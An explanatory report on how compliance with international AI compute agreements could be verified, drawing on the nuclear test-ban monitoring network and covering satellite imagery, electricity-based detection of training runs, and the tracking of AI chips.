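# A global monitoring network for AI agreements, modeled on the nuclear test-ban system

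## The nuclear test-ban monitoring network and proposals to copy it for AI

A global monitoring network for artificial intelligence (AI) would be a standing international system for collecting data on electricity use, heat and chip shipments, so that states could tell whether others were keeping to an AI agreement. No such network exists. Its model is the International Monitoring System (IMS), a worldwide set of sensor stations that detect nuclear explosions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, provides for the IMS, and the CTBTO, an organization in Vienna, runs it.

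Developers create an AI model through a training run, a computation that uses many specialized chips for weeks or months. The chips are in data centers, buildings that supply large numbers of computers with power and cooling. Researchers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which an agreement would ban a run or require a state to declare it. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) put the training runs of that year's most powerful models at about 10²⁵ FLOP.

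States might want such limits because they fear what the most capable models could do, or because none dares to slow down alone. But a state that kept to a limit while a rival ignored it would fall behind, so before signing, each would want a way to check that the others were complying.

### How the International Monitoring System works

When complete, the IMS will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, 337 facilities in all. The table combines planned numbers from the CTBTO's page *The International Monitoring System* with progress figures from its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

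| Sensor type | Planned stations | Certified at end of 2025 | What the stations pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic, primary | 50 | 45 | Shock waves through the ground |
| Seismic, auxiliary | 120 | 110 | The same, as additional data on request |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | Sound waves through the ocean |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | Sound in the atmosphere too low for human hearing |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | Radioactive particles and gases in the air |

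The seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations record waves, from which analysts can work out when and where something happened and how large it was. Waves alone may not show whether an explosion was nuclear, since a large mining blast also shakes the ground. Radionuclide stations can supply that evidence, but they depend on the wind, and an explosion deep underground may release very little radioactive material. Background levels of radioactive xenon in the air also vary a great deal, and in 2025 the CTBTO was using three transportable detectors in Japan to study them. According to the CTBTO's *Overview of the verification regime*, states are to notify the organization, on a voluntary basis, of any chemical explosion of 300 tonnes or more, which can make such blasts easier to tell apart from nuclear tests.

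Local institutions operate the stations under contract, so the people who look after a sensor may well work in the country it is meant to monitor. For this reason, each station digitally signs its data, and the equipment enclosures have devices that reveal tampering. The stations send their data in near real time to the International Data Centre in Vienna by satellite, cellular, internet and land links.

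At the treaty's International Data Centre, software produces a first list of events one hour behind real time, using the primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations. A second list follows at four hours, with data from the auxiliary seismic and infrasound stations, and a third at six hours, with data that arrived late. *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*, by Qorbani, Wang and colleagues, describes how analysts then review the third list. They correct the timings, add signals that the software overlooked and search the recordings for events it missed. An event enters the final reviewed bulletin only if at least three primary stations recorded it. The target is to issue that bulletin within ten days, which would become two days once the treaty is in force.

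Human analysts substantially change the software's list of events. Between June 1999 and May 2023 the software listed 1.27 million events, while the reviewed bulletins contained 760,000. The gap understates the corrections because analysts add events as well as remove them. Human review is also the bottleneck. Qorbani and colleagues estimated that at least 20 percent of the work exceeded the capacity of the analysis team, which often needed two outside helpers. In 2025 the member states' technical working group approved NET-VISA, a machine-learning program, as the analysts' new starting point.

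Other software then sorts the reviewed events by likely cause. According to Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, also at the CTBTO, it usually screens out about 32 percent as natural or non-nuclear. It does not consider the 35 percent that fall below magnitude 3.5, and another 19 percent have too little data. The program considers the remaining 14 percent but cannot screen them out. Almost all of these are presumably earthquakes or industrial blasts, but the automatic criteria are not enough to confirm this.

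The CTBTO then sends both the raw recordings and its own analysis to all member states "for their assessment", and each government decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. A state with good seismologists can redo the analysis from the raw data, so it doesn't have to trust the CTBTO's. The CTBTO provides software, equipment and training to states without such expertise.

Under the treaty, a state that suspects a test can ask the other state for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours, or request an on-site inspection, in which an international team searches an area of up to 1,000 square kilometers. The treaty text, reprinted in *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), creates an Executive Council of 51 member states to decide on inspection requests. Approval requires at least 30 votes, slightly fewer than the two-thirds majority of 34 needed for most other matters of substance.

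Neither step is available yet, because both require the treaty to be in force. In November 2026 the CTBTO rehearsed an inspection in Namibia, in its first field exercise on this scale since 2014. The exercise simulated a violation, and teams played the inspectors and the inspected state. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were taking part.

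### Record, cost and legal status

North Korea is the only state that has declared nuclear tests since the network began operating on a large scale, and the IMS detected all six, from 2006 to 2017. Member states had the location, magnitude, time and depth within two hours. The data can also clear a state of suspicion. Two earthquakes in northern Iran in late 2024 set off social media claims of secret nuclear tests. Floyd rejected the claims based on the recordings, Rudaw reported.

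Running the network costs less than one might expect, given its stations in Antarctica and cables on the seabed. The 2026 budget is 139.3 million US dollars if one euro is counted as one dollar (80.6 million dollars plus 58.7 million euros). The staff numbered 325 at the end of 2025. Upkeep is the harder problem. More than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support in 2025, and the CTBTO worked on 62 projects to replace or renovate aging equipment. The member states froze the budget in nominal terms for 2026 and 2027, and by the end of 2025 they had paid only about 84 percent of that year's contributions, compared with roughly 95 percent a year earlier. The European Union's *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-sixth session* (2026) expressed concern about the freeze's effect on the stations. In June the members had still not agreed on an updated budget for 2027.

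The CTBTO is still legally a preparatory commission because the test-ban treaty is not yet in force. The CTBTO (2026) counted 188 signatories and 179 ratifications after Tonga ratified in July, but the treaty requires ratification by all 44 states on a fixed list, and nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. The monitoring network operates provisionally, with 307 of its 337 facilities certified, but inspections to follow up suspicious signals cannot take place until the treaty takes effect.

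### The allegation about June 2020

In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting secret nuclear tests and trying to hide the seismic evidence. NTD's *US Releases New Details on Alleged 2020 Chinese Nuclear Test* quotes DiNanno describing preparations for tests with "designated yields in the hundreds of tons". The United States said one test took place on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, China's old test site. China denied it, according to ThePrint.

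The CTBTO (2026) first responded on 6 February, saying that its stations had detected no event with the characteristics of a nuclear test explosion on the date in question and that later, more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. It added that the IMS can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb. In a second statement, on 17 February, the CTBTO (2026) reported that station PS23 in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 UTC. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the CTBTO could not assess their cause with confidence from these data alone.

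As of October, nobody had independently confirmed the US accusations, and data from other civilian seismic networks were also inconclusive, according to Daryl Kimball in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). President Trump had by then threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis". Trevithick (2026) reported in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that US scientists working on detection had used ordinary explosives to imitate a decoupled test, in which a large underground cavity muffles the shock.

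The IMS worked as designed in this case, but its recordings could not establish whether China had conducted a nuclear test. Although the treaty bans all nuclear explosions, the sensors become unreliable at yields somewhere below 500 tonnes, and inspections were supposed to cover these smaller explosions. Unlike the test ban's negotiators, those drafting an AI agreement could choose a compute threshold based partly on what their sensors could detect.

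### Proposals for an AI counterpart

The most explicit proposal to carry this design over to AI dates from June 2026. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, published by Uppsala University, start from the assumption that a multilateral AI treaty exists and ask what inspection system it would need. They leave aside whether the United States and China would ever agree to one. Their answer is a new organization with a "Global AI Monitoring Network" as its first layer. The network would take in four kinds of data:

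- power-grid data;
- semiconductor export data;
- patterns in the use of cloud computing services;
- telemetry, meaning automatic reports from computing equipment, which operators would supply voluntarily.

On-site inspections form the second layer. An anomaly in the data or a request from a state could trigger one, and inspectors would also routinely visit the largest facilities.

The argument rests on a dataset from the university's Alva Myrdal Centre, which covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspect each other in 95 percent of cases and an institution inspects them in 4.9 percent. In multilateral treaties, the institutional share is 47.4 percent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain the difference by noting that two states can organize mutual visits but a hundred cannot easily do so, and that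 a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politics. Institutional inspectors also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. Examples of remote monitoring include the IMS and the cameras and seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps at nuclear sites.

These figures support the proposal's general design better than its details. There are only 99 mechanisms in total, so 4.9 percent of the bilateral ones is at most a handful of cases, and the ratios are rough. Even among the multilateral treaties, only a minority use institutional inspectors. The figures also show what negotiators chose, not what caught violators.

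Article IV of the test-ban treaty, which is not in force, forbids interference with national technical means, a state's own remote methods of observation such as satellites. The Uppsala proposal mistakenly treats such a clause in a multilateral AI treaty as new, because all ten in the dataset come from bilateral treaties.

The proposal differs most from the test ban in how inspections begin. Under the test-ban treaty, a government must request an inspection and win 30 votes. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states tend not to demand challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspect. They want a sufficiently odd pattern of computing to trigger an inspection automatically, without any state having to accuse another. This would remove a political obstacle, but it would also make the system depend heavily on the trigger. The reviewed IMS bulletins averaged about 32,000 events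 a year, and the software could not screen out 14 percent of them, or some 4,400. Inspecting every one of those would be unworkable. An AI network would need a far more selective trigger, and it would lack the decades of recorded events that seismologists used to tune theirs. The proposal leaves the trigger's calibration to later work.

The Uppsala proposal concedes that staffing would be another difficulty. Inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI development may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspection procedures would also become outdated quickly, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. The procedures of the Chemical Weapons Convention, by comparison, have stayed largely the same since 1997.

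The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, an Australian commentary from September 2026, considers who might lead the building of such a system. It argues that states without leading AI companies, such as Australia, make better verifiers because they are not tempted to go easy on their own companies or to use an inspection to learn a rival's methods. Australia took a similar lead in 1996, when the test-ban negotiations worked by consensus and a single state could block the text. It took the draft directly to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it. Australia now hosts 21 IMS facilities, the third most of any country. The commentary recommends that the Australian government fund research on AI verification and test instruments in working data centers, of which the country has 160. These tests would include experiments on whether electricity use can reveal AI training.

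The commentary admits that Beijing would hardly see an American ally as neutral. The precedent is also mixed. Australia's move led to a text, an organization and a working network, which is a considerable achievement for a state without nuclear weapons. But it could not produce the ratifications, and thirty years later the United States and China are both among the nine states whose required ratifications are still missing. An AI agreement would depend on the same two countries because the leading developers are based there. Middle powers could well develop the instruments and supply inspectors whom both sides tolerate, but that would not bring either country into an agreement.

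### Ten methods of verification

The idea of a monitoring network for AI came after the list of things it might measure. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues set out ten verification methods for detecting training runs that break an agreed rule, such as a compute threshold, and data centers that exceed agreed limits or that a state has hidden. They sorted the methods by whose cooperation each one needs.

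Five methods need no cooperation from the suspected state, and the paper calls them national technical means: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, analysis of customs data, and financial intelligence. In arms control, the term usually refers more narrowly to satellites and similar equipment. Three other methods are inspections, which require access to data centers, chip factories, and the offices of AI developers. The last two rely on chips that would report their location or send a notice when someone used them in a forbidden way. The countries that make advanced chips would have to agree on how to build them.

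Wasil and colleagues compiled their list of methods from the literature on AI governance and on verification in fields such as nuclear security and arms control, and from informal interviews with experts. They describe the process as unsystematic. For each method, they give a precedent and at least one way to evade it, but they don't estimate how often the method would succeed. The list therefore cannot show how well a system built from these methods would perform.

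The paper justifies combining the methods with a "Swiss cheese" model, in which every slice has holes but several slices together may leave no hole that goes all the way through. If three methods each missed a hidden data center 40 percent of the time, and did so independently, all three would miss it only 6.4 percent of the time. Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons, but a capable state would plan against all three at once. One well-funded project could use all of the paper's own examples of evasion: an underground facility avoids satellites, a site inside a power plant disguises the electricity use, and chips from a domestic factory never pass through customs. The chance of missing such a project would be much closer to 40 percent than to 6.4 percent. Whistleblowers and financial records might still expose it, since it would need many people and a lot of money.

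Wasil and colleagues cite the CTBTO as a precedent only for its on-site inspections, under the heading of visits to chip factories. They do not cite the IMS sensors as a model. For remote sensing, they cite the IAEA, which uses satellite images to check states' declarations and plan its inspections. For energy monitoring, they cite economic researchers who compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suspected that the growth figures were too high.

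## What satellites and electricity data can reveal about AI training

A data center turns almost all of its electricity into heat, which its cooling system has to carry away. An outsider can therefore try to estimate the center's power use from either its electricity or its heat. Meters record the electricity, while satellites can photograph the cooling equipment or measure the warmth it gives off.

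### From electricity to FLOP

A simple relation links electricity to the size of a training run:

FLOP = power × time × FLOP per joule

Power is in watts and time in seconds, and a joule is one watt for one second. The last term, FLOP per joule, depends on the chips and how efficiently the developer uses them. An H100, the Nvidia chip used to train many 2024 models, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second in training and draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling. At that rate, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the 2024 figure from Wasil and colleagues, needs about 0.97 terawatt-hours (TWh).

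Newer chips need less power for the same amount of computing. *Colossus 2*, a page in the research group Epoch AI's database of data centers, describes a site in Memphis with Nvidia's later B200 and B300 chips. In August 2026 the site had the computing capacity of an estimated 1.1 million H100s on 946 megawatts (MW) of IT power, which covers only the computers. That is 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, or about 1.2 with the 40 percent that Epoch AI adds by default for cooling and other overheads. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, most leading developers also train with 8-bit numbers now, which the chips process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The table assumes that developers achieve 40 percent of the chips' peak speed in both cases.

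| A run of 10²⁷ FLOP | H100, 16-bit | B200 and B300, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Useful FLOP per second, per H100-equivalent | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 7.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 1.4 kW | 1.2 kW |
| Total energy | 0.97 TWh | 0.42 TWh |
| Needed to finish in 100 days | 290,000 H100s, 405 MW | 146,000 H100-equivalents, 174 MW |
| Needed to finish in a year | 79,000 H100s, 111 MW | 40,000 H100-equivalents, 48 MW |

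Each B200 counts as more than two H100s, so the 100-day run would take fewer than 75,000 B200s. All of Colossus 2 could finish the same run in about 13 days.

An observer who knows only how much energy a training run used has to guess how much computing it involved. With 16-bit numbers, the same run on the newer chips would need 0.83 TWh, twice as much. The type of chip matters even more. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW at a Google site in September 2026 and projects 904,000 on 395 MW for 2028. Each megawatt would then support 2.7 times as much computing, so an observer would also want to know which chips were installed.

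Energy figures are more reliable for ruling out a training run. Even if B200s and B300s ran constantly at their full 8-bit speed and cooling used no energy, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would use about 0.12 TWh. A site with these chips that averaged less than 14 MW over a year could not have completed such a run alone in that time.

### Estimating the size of a known site

Satellite images can show most of what surrounds AI chips, though not the chips themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the features an analyst can identify when each pixel covers 50 centimeters or less, including the main halls, substations, rows of backup generators and the large fans of cooling towers. Seeing the smaller fans on air-cooled chillers generally requires pixels finer than 30 centimeters. A warehouse can be as big as a data center,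 but it has trucks and loading areas along its edges instead of cooling units.

Epoch AI estimates a data center's power from its cooling equipment. It counts the units and their fans, measures the fans' diameter and the floor space, and applies a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. At Google's Omaha site, one building has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure implied by the water flow in a permit document.

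Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of other available figures, such as estimates based on the number of chips. That comparison somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

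An error of 40 percent would be tolerable for many purposes, such as telling a 50 MW site from a 500 MW one, but not for enforcing a limit to within 10 percent. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that images provide little information about the number and type of chips or about power consumption. Epoch AI's results answer this objection for power capacity, but not for chips. Epoch usually infers the type of chip from when a building opened and what its owner was buying at the time.

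Images also give early warning of large data centers, which take months or years to build. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico had foundations and early structural work in June 2026 but no finished roofs or working cooling. This was consistent with its projected completion in 2028. Images can also be used to check company statements. The Federation of American Scientists found discrepancies between the announcements and what was on the ground in its case studies of a site in the United Arab Emirates and the first Colossus site in Memphis.

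### Measuring heat from space

A cooling tower looks much the same in a photograph whether or not the computers it cools are running. Thermal sensors can help, but the public ones have coarse resolution. The Landsat satellites record surface temperature at 100 meters per pixel every 16 days, according to *HeatMat* (2026), a paper on simulating city temperatures. NASA's ECOSTRESS instrument on the International Space Station achieves 70 meters, but its dataset *ECOSTRESS Swath Land Surface Temperature and Emissivity Instantaneous L2 Global 70 m* covers only latitudes between 52° north and 52° south, which excludes most of Russia and Britain.

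Commercial sensors have much finer resolution than Landsat's. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, at 3.5 meters. About 800 of its pixels would fit into one of Landsat's. According to the company, the image shows which cooling systems and substations are under load. Developments Today's *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure* reported that SatVu's second satellite, HotSat-2, was returning pictures of energy facilities by May 2026. In SatVu's *Hot or Not*, analysts matched the heat at a gas-liquefaction plant to individual exhaust stacks and concluded that the plant had started operating. These claims come from a company that sells such images, and the analysts already knew the plant's layout. But an inspectorate monitoring a declared data center would also be looking at a known facility and would want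 to know whether it was running.

The Rockdale image also shows the method's main weakness, which is that bitcoin mines and AI data centers look alike. Both have rows of computers, chillers and substations, and their heat looks the same. Clouds can also block the view, and a satellite that passes only occasionally can't watch a training run continuously over the weeks or months it lasts.

Claims that coarser satellites can detect the heat of data centers need more caution. Fortune (2026) reported on a study of more than 6,000 data centers that found an average rise of about 2°C in the land temperature around them. On a personal blog, Andy Masley objected that the warming almost certainly comes from the buildings' surfaces, not waste heat, and that a supermarket would have the same effect. According to the Pulitzer Center, the Uruguayan outlet Amenaza Roboto used Landsat data to find a heat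 island at a data center of at most 12 MW. Detecting the heat of such a small site would be impressive, but the same objection may apply, because a roof and a car park are warmer than a field even when the servers are off. A better test would compare the building before and after its servers start up.

A single data center can give off more waste heat than 40,000 households, and condensers blow out air 8 to 14°C warmer than their surroundings, according to ASU News' *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026). Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising for this reason, but they note that an operator could release the heat into a large body of water. A thermal satellite would then detect much less heat, although the construction of the cooling system might still be visible.

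### Finding a site that nobody has declared

Most of this work begins with an already published location. Epoch AI finds data centers through company announcements, news reports, permits and social media posts, then examines satellite images of them. After reading that Amazon had built in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched the county and recognized the buildings from another Amazon site in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while examining a Meta data center in Ohio.

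Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. This figure is not a detection rate, because the group concentrates on large and recent sites, mostly in the United States, whose owners were not trying to hide them. A state building a secret data center would publish no permits or press releases, so the share found could be much lower. But a government with its own satellites could search far more land than a small research group, and Wasil and colleagues suggest using machine learning to sort through the images.

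Small facilities are also harder to identify. The Federation of American Scientists concentrated on facilities of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings in cities. Epoch AI warns that many sites below 100 MW could together provide significant computing. On current hardware, a year-long run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs only about 48 MW, at or below the bottom of the Federation's range. A building's design can also make a data center harder to recognize. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips.

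For such reasons, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, classes satellite and infrared images as supplementary. It proposes using them, along with whistleblower reports and national intelligence, to choose sites for inspection. It also notes that hiding a data center can create other risks of exposure. For example, an underwater data center would be invisible from above, but few companies know how to build one, and their employees could reveal it.

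### What total electricity use can show

Electricity data come from several places, and their value depends on how often somebody takes a reading.

| Who holds the data | Typical frequency of readings | What the data can show |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity utility | Every 15 to 60 minutes, for billing | Total energy, and so a ceiling on computation |
| Grid operator | Every few seconds, at substations | Size of the load, sudden starts and stops |
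| Data center, or an inspector's meter on the site | As often as the meter allows | The rhythm of the computation |

A foreign government has no automatic right to another country's electricity data. Wasil and colleagues mention getting grid data through espionage or through devices that measure activity on the grid. Under an agreement, a state could hand over its utilities' records, as the Uppsala proposal for a monitoring network implies. But the state would then be reporting on itself, whereas the nuclear network's stations sign their data to guard against tampering.

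A large load on the grid could also be an aluminum smelter or a bitcoin mine. Satellite images would usually identify the smelter. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier can check mining output quickly and with near certainty, so a mine could prove what its computers had been doing.

Some data centers barely appear in grid data because they generate their own electricity. The data company Cleanview lists 59 such projects, which it traced through air-quality permits and satellite images. One site in Shackelford County, Texas, has a projected capacity of 2 gigawatts and will run on its own gas-fired network, according to Epoch AI.

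Gas turbines, however, emit nitrogen oxides that satellites can detect. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) reports measurements of this pollution from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2, made with NASA's TEMPO satellite instrument. TEMPO takes hourly readings, with pixels of 2 by 4.5 kilometers. That is enough to detect a plant supplying nearly a gigawatt, though in an industrial area its emissions could be hard to separate from those of other sources. TEMPO observes only North America, and nuclear and solar plants emit no nitrogen oxides.

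Suppose an inspector has a trustworthy meter at a declared site and wants to know whether anything ran beyond the permitted computing the operator reported. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared computing could go undetected despite the meter reading. Some could, because the energy per operation varies. On Nvidia's older A100 chip, they measured 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mostly on the number format. Even for 16-bit work alone, the range was 1.1 to 2.2 picojoules, because the values being multiplied affect how many transistors switch.

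The inspector has to accept any total that honest work could have produced. If the declared work really cost less than that, the difference could have paid for hidden work:

hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × (*r*ₕᵢgₕ − *r*ₗₒw) + idle-energy uncertainty) ÷ *r*ₕᵢddₑₙ

*r*ₕᵢgₕ and *r*ₗₒw are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, and *r*ₕᵢddₑₙ is the lowest plausible energy per hidden operation. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. In the worst case, when declared work occupies 42 percent of the chip, the upper limit on hidden work is 1.16 times everything the chip could have done in the declared format. The limit can exceed one because hidden work might use a faster format. Kimpson and colleagues also ran honest and cheating workloads that used the same total energy, and the cheating workloads hid 41 percent of the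 chip's capacity.

Total energy alone is a weak check on a site that may legally run large amounts of inference (finished models answering requests). If the inspector also repeats the declared work on separate hardware and measures its energy, the ceiling falls to 0.34. It falls to 0.071 if one also assumes that the hidden work resembles the parts of a real language model that the researchers measured, and to 0.059 with a tighter estimate of idle power as well. But repeating the work helps only if the inspector knows the original chips' clock speed; otherwise the ceiling stays at about one. Nobody yet has a deployable way to measure that speed independently.

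### Telling training from inference

Power use during training rises and falls in a regular cycle. In a large run, all the chips compute for a moment, then exchange results before starting the next step, and they draw less power during the exchange. The cycle takes about a second. Inference handles separate batches of requests, so its fluctuations are less regular. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites Meta's experience with Llama 3.1 405B, whose training caused sudden power swings "on the order of tens of megawatts" across the data center. Operators of data centers and grids already treat such swings as an engineering problem.

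Training also uses three times as much energy as inference to process the same amount of text, as *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) explains. Each training step includes a second pass through the model to work out how to adjust it, and this pass takes twice as much computation as the first. But an electricity meter doesn't record how much text was processed, and a busy inference site can use as much energy as a training run.

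In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested whether electrical measurements can reveal what an Nvidia H200 chip is doing. They clamped a probe around one chip's power cables and took 930 five-second recordings at ten million samples per second. The recordings covered training and inference with 17 openly available language models, as well as 25 activities unrelated to AI. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI activity with 97 percent accuracy, including for models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training appeared when the chip updated the model. The researchers then disguised the training in four ways. An improved classifier still detected at least 99 percent of training under three of the disguises. The fourth reduced detection to between 48 and 88 percent, but an additional rule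 raised it to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

A classifier may miss a disguise that its designers did not think of. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only the permitted work, so that anything unlike it would raise an alarm. On one H200, the method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows containing training. It also caught all 188 training episodes hidden among inference in a day's test, usually within about three seconds. But if an operator includes training in the original recording, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of a fault. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips with separate monitors would produce over 11,000 false alarms an hour, so an inspectorate would have to combine the signals before acting on them.

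One meter for the whole building would be far more practical. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter and searched its readings for the one-second cycle. The cycle drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so they used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a changing frequency. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Billing data are thousands of times too slow, and even readings every few seconds would miss the cycle.

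Checking every five minutes with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at each honest site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence over a whole day, which produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a hidden run. The most effective disguise they found still escaped detection in 13 percent of runs after a day, but in a small experiment it needed 93 percent more computation to train an equally good model. It is unknown whether a leading model would require as large an increase in computation.

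The method detects training by a regular cycle in power use. Some inference jobs and the chips' own power controls can produce similar cycles, so inspectors would need a list of these innocent sources at each site. A large enough battery could also hide training by smoothing out the cycle, and an operator might install one for a legitimate reason, such as protecting the grid. Placing the meter between the battery and the chips would restore the signal but would require more intrusive access.

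None of these experiments used a meter at a working AI data center. The simulation uses published measurements of training, but the researchers devised its model of inference themselves, and data center operators keep their detailed power readings private. Pilot tests at real sites would be a sensible next step. Baker and colleagues warn that precise accounting might eventually require a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. Using one sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less exact. Either way, the host state would have to let inspectors install and protect their equipment inside the data center, which it could do only for sites it had declared.

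## Tracking AI chips from factory to data center

Counting chips can indicate whether a state might have undeclared data centers, because even a secret data center needs chips and very few factories can make them.

### The chokepoints in chip production

One company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to manufacture most of the world's advanced AI chips and does much of the packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes as stacks of memory placed next to the processor to feed it data. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 factories make leading AI chips.

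Inspectors could compare records from different points in this chain. For example, a B200 contains eight memory stacks, so a packaging plant that received eight million stacks should have produced about a million B200s, minus defects. If the plant reported far fewer, its operator would have to explain where the rest of the memory went.

China has loosened these chokepoints only slightly. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. The share could be around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory, which appears to be its tightest constraint. But even a small share can be a lot of chips, since 4 percent would be 400,000 H100-equivalents for every 10 million from Nvidia. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Based on Colossus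 2's size in August, that is about 77,000 H100-equivalents, almost enough to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a year.

### How chip accounting would work

The basic sum is simple:

chips unaccounted for = chips produced − chips located − chips retired

Inspectors would start counting at the factory, recording each finished chip and its serial number. Without this total, they could check the chips on a list but couldn't tell whether the list was complete.

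Sales provide the next record. Manufacturers know who bought their chips, but outsiders have to estimate even the number sold. Epoch AI estimates it from Nvidia's revenue and prices, because Nvidia doesn't consistently break down its sales by chip. Nvidia's revenue from data center computing was $102.3 billion in its 2025 fiscal year. At an average of $30,000 per chip, that would be 3.4 million chips, but at $35,000, only 2.9 million. Outsiders can therefore use financial data to confirm the general scale of production, but they could easily miss 100,000 chips.

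When chips cross a border, both countries' customs services should record them, and a mismatch can reveal smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two sets of records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Customs categories are often too broad to identify AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $1.87 billion in March 2025, but this category includes laptops as well as AI servers. Some exporters also make false declarations. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes servers that arrived falsely declared as electric components.

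Once the chips are in a data center, its operator would enter their location in a registry. Inspectors would then look for a random sample of the serial numbers instead of checking every chip. If 1 percent of the chips listed at a large site were missing, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip.

Owners would have to update the registry whenever they sold or moved chips. Resale is already hard to track. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarizes a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Owners would also need to provide evidence when they retired a chip, since they could report it as broken and then have it repaired.

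Suppose factories have produced 10 million chips and inspectors cannot account for 1 percent of them, or 100,000 chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second each, the missing chips could together finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days. If they were B200s, the run would take less than half as long. An agreement would therefore need to count computing capacity as well as chips.

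Epoch AI's estimates imply that the real stock is larger, with a world total of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Its *AI chips* reports that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the same percentage went missing every year, the hidden capacity would grow just as quickly.

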